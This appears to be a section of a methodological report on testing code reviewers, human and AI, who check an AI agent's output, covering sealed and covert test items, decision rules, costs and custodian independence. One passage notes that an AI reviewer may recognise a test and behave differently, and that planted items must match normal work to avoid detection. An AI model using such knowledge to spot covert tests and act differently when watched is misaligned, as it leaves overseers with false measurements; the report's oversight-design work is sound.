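A very low score can still show who might need help. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 75% would find 15 or fewer of the 30 faults less than 0.3% of the time. If all 40 reviewers were that good, only about one round of testing in ten would wrongly flag any of them. The right response to such a score is to talk with the reviewer and look more closely at their recent work.

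The ten sealed items that a reviewer doesn't see in the open test can serve as covert tests. The custodian plants them in the reviewer's normal work in the weeks before the open test, and balances the draw so that each item is open for 30 reviewers and covert for ten. The open and covert hit rates cover the same items, as in the study of blood samples, and the company can measure the gap between them to within about 5 percentage points. For a reviewer who checks 1,000 pieces of code in half a year, ten planted faults raise the share of faulty work by only one percentage point. Before the code goes into use, the custodian must remove any planted fault that the reviewer missed.

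The company allows five looks at the sealed results in 18 months, one for the report after each test and two for unforeseen questions. It ends the test early if the average hit rate on sealed items reaches 90%, or if the AI agent changes so much that its mistakes no longer resemble those in the items. If a leak spoils one set of 40 items, the pool lasts only a year.

### Decision rules

The company should decide how it will respond to each likely pattern of results before it sees any, because afterwards people will tend to favour the explanation that suits them.

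| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Practised scores up, sealed and transfer scores flat | Remembered answers | Replace worn practice items and teach kinds of fault instead of single cases |
| Practised and sealed scores up, transfer scores flat | Familiarity with the generator | Add practice items from another source and give reviewers no extra authority |
| Practised and sealed scores up, transfer scores down | A shortcut that fails on real work | Stop the training and look for giveaways in the items |
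| All three up, false alarms steady | Better skill | Continue, and check the covert results |
| All three up, false alarms also up | Greater willingness to flag | Compare d′ and practise on more sound items |
| Open scores up, covert scores flat | Extra effort during tests | Look at workload and time pressure in normal work |
| Sealed scores up sharply in a group that had no new training | A leak | Investigate, and void the result if the leak is confirmed |

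The company should call a transfer score "flat" only if the margin of error rules out a gain large enough to justify the training. Suppose a 10-point gain would justify the cost, and the score has a margin of 7 points. If the score rises by 1 point, the true change is probably between −6 and +8, which is below 10, so the company can call the result flat. A 5-point rise isn't statistically significant either, but its range is −2 to +12, so the company doesn't know whether the training works. It should then collect more transfer results before it expands or cancels the course.

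Familiarity with the generator is the hardest cause to confirm, because reviewers may instead have learned to find a kind of fault that is common in real work but rare in the transfer set. The custodian can check by comparing results for each kind of fault. If reviewers improved on wrong comparison operators in both sets but on nothing else, they learned a real but narrow skill. The transfer set has eight such faults among its 40 items, so this result is only a hint, and the company should test it on new items.

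When the scores differ, reviewers' permission to approve more important work should depend on the transfer score. The practised score is useful for planning lessons but shouldn't count towards any decision about people.

### Changes for AI overseers

If the developer resets an AI reviewer after each test, how long the sealed pool lasts depends on the number of looks rather than the number of months, so limiting looks matters even more than it does with human reviewers.

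The pool can also be much larger. With 2,000 faulty items and a hit rate of 75%, the standard error is about 1 point. But suppose a program made all 2,000 by applying 20 kinds of alteration, and hit rates vary between kinds with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average hit rate then has a standard error of at least 15 / √20, or 3.4 points, as an estimate of how well the reviewer finds faults in general, however many items the program produces.

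For the same reason, the company should separate the generators and not just the items. If it has eight generators, five could supply the practice and sealed pools, and the other three could supply only the transfer set. The repeated behaviours in *AuditBench* show that a random split of the items wouldn't be enough. Two programs that use the same templates count as one generator, even if different people wrote them.

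The custodian also has to search the reviewer's training data for the items, including reworded versions. If the company can't access that data, it should use only items written after the developer collected the data.

An outside provider may change a model without changing its name. Cruz and Aji suggest including a few duplicate items to detect inconsistent answers, but acknowledge that no such procedure can reveal everything that happens behind a provider's interface. They recommend reporting results for externally hosted models separately from results for models the organisers run themselves. A company should do the same and measure a new baseline after every update.

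Covert cases are useful for AI reviewers too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The planted code has to match normal work in length, file names and history, since a model can detect patterns that people miss.

The custodian may want an AI model to mark reviewers' written explanations. The ISO/IEC draft requires certifying bodies that use AI to have subject experts validate the AI's results. A custodian could do this by having such experts mark a random sample of the same explanations.

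### Cost

Suppose each item takes four hours to write and check, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each item in a test. The first 600 items then take 2,400 hours. After that, the company needs only 200 new items every 18 months, because used sealed items refill the practice pool. Writing and checking those takes 800 hours. Over the three tests, each reviewer judges 250 faulty items and as many sound ones, which takes the 40 reviewers about 1,670 hours in total. Ten outsiders who try the sealed and transfer items, mixed with as many sound ones, need about 330 hours. The recurring work comes to roughly 2,800 hours every 18 months, or between 2% and 3% of the 40 reviewers' working time, not counting the custodian's pay.

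Nuclear plants have made the same objection. One complained to the NRC that keeping instructors who know the examination away from training led to "excessive staffing". In its published answer, the NRC replied that the separation addressed concerns about security, independence and public confidence, and that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own association, had recommended a similar rule. The NRC would consider unusual situations individually but would not change the rule for everyone. It also refused to let plants reuse practical tests the next day, even if applicants signed a confidentiality agreement.

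A company with fewer resources should reduce the number of tests before it gives up the custodian. Testing once a year instead of twice makes the sealed pool last three years, although the company waits longer for each result. But if a leak goes unnoticed, the company may pay for all the tests and learn nothing.

The full scheme isn't worthwhile for a company with five reviewers. Without a tryout, the change between two tests has a margin of error of about 12 points, even if each reviewer sees 30 of the 40 sealed items. Several small companies could share a pool of items and a custodian, and test all their reviewers on the same day. The NRC asks plants whose examinations come from the same contractor to consider the distance between the plants and the time between the examinations, because applicants at one plant might hear about the other's test.

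### Too few real cases

Many companies won't have 80 real faults for a transfer set. Somebody noticed the faults they do have, so these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. The most useful are faults that a reviewer missed and that later caused trouble, because they are known to get past people. Faults that a later check caught before they caused trouble are also useful and probably more common.

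A company with 20 real cases could add 60 items from a second generator and report the two groups separately. Given the spread of difficulty assumed above, the average score on the 20 real cases has a standard error of at least 4.5 points, so the company could detect a large failure to transfer but not a small one. A single combined score would look more precise, but the artificial items would dominate it.

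In its 2019 audit of covert tests at American airports, GAO recommended that the TSA choose test scenarios according to risk. Similarly, a company testing code reviewers might include more items on missing security checks than on display errors, even if display errors are more common. The score would then measure how well reviewers find serious faults, so the company shouldn't use it to estimate how many faults they catch overall.

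### Withheld feedback

Gaube and colleagues consider feedback one of the things that help people interpret what they see. In the worked example, sealing items delays feedback only briefly, because each sealed item counts in only one test and reviewers get the answers immediately afterwards. No reviewer has seen the items that remain sealed, so no one is waiting for feedback on them. Reviewers also have 400 practice items with full feedback, enough for about 15 a week until the second test.

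The first transfer items are an exception, because reviewers wait a year for the answers. If the first test shows that most reviewers miss a dangerous kind of fault, the company should teach them about it at once, using other examples. This makes the later transfer score harder to interpret, but the company shouldn't expose customers to a known weakness for a year to protect a measurement.

### Covert testing and trust

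Reviewers may resent hidden tests, especially if they first learn about them after failing one. The company should announce beforehand that it plants about ten faults per reviewer in each half-year, and explain what it does with the results. The announcement reveals little, since reviewers still don't know which pieces of work are tests. It may also make them more careful in all their work, which is good for the company but means the covert score no longer measures how they would work without such tests.

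The company shouldn't use covert results to reward or punish individuals. With ten planted faults and a hit rate of 75%, one reviewer's score has a standard error of about 14 points. The reviewer also isn't always to blame for a miss. The DHS Office of Inspector General designed its undercover airport tests to examine the checkpoint as a whole, and found failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. Similarly, a code reviewer might miss a planted fault because the review tool hid the changed file.

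Another danger of covert tests is that a reviewer may dismiss a serious real fault as a test. Reviewers should therefore respond to every fault the same way, and the custodian should reveal a planted fault only after the reviewer has reported it or approved the work.

### Custodians with a stake in the scores

A custodian may want good results if the company tells customers or regulators that its reviewers are improving, because reporting otherwise may make the custodian unpopular. A custodian whose budget grows when reviewers do badly has the opposite incentive. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies treats pressure from a parent organisation to raise or lower a standard as undue influence, and under its draft, examiners should have no stake in the outcome. The custodian's pay and promotion therefore shouldn't depend on scores, and the custodian should report to someone who is responsible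 for neither the training nor the release of the product.

Separation within one organisation may not be enough. In 2015, the TSA concluded that one of its own covert-testing programmes was unreliable and that its pass rates were probably too high, according to GAO. The discrepancy emerged when an independent contractor tested the same kind of screening, GAO told Congress. The company in the example could have an outsider run one of its three tests. Half the items in that test should come from the custodian and half should be new, to separate the effect of who runs the test from the effect of the items. With 20 items in each half, comparing the halves would have a margin of error of at least 12 points, so it could reveal gross inflation but not a small bias.

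An outsider can also compare the published fingerprint with the items, and the log of looks with the reports that managers received. Cruz and Aji propose separate groups to set the rules, choose the tasks, run the evaluation and write the report. A company with 40 reviewers would struggle to staff four groups, but it can have someone other than the custodian write the report.

The final check is the record of faults that reach customers. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a custodian's figures should eventually agree with that record. If 100 faults a year reach the reviewers, raising their hit rate on real work from 75% to 85% would cut the number that get through from about 25 to about 15. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size in a single year, so the company would need to compare about two years before the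 improvement with two years after it. The AI agent would also have to produce roughly the same number of faults throughout, which is unlikely if the company keeps updating it.
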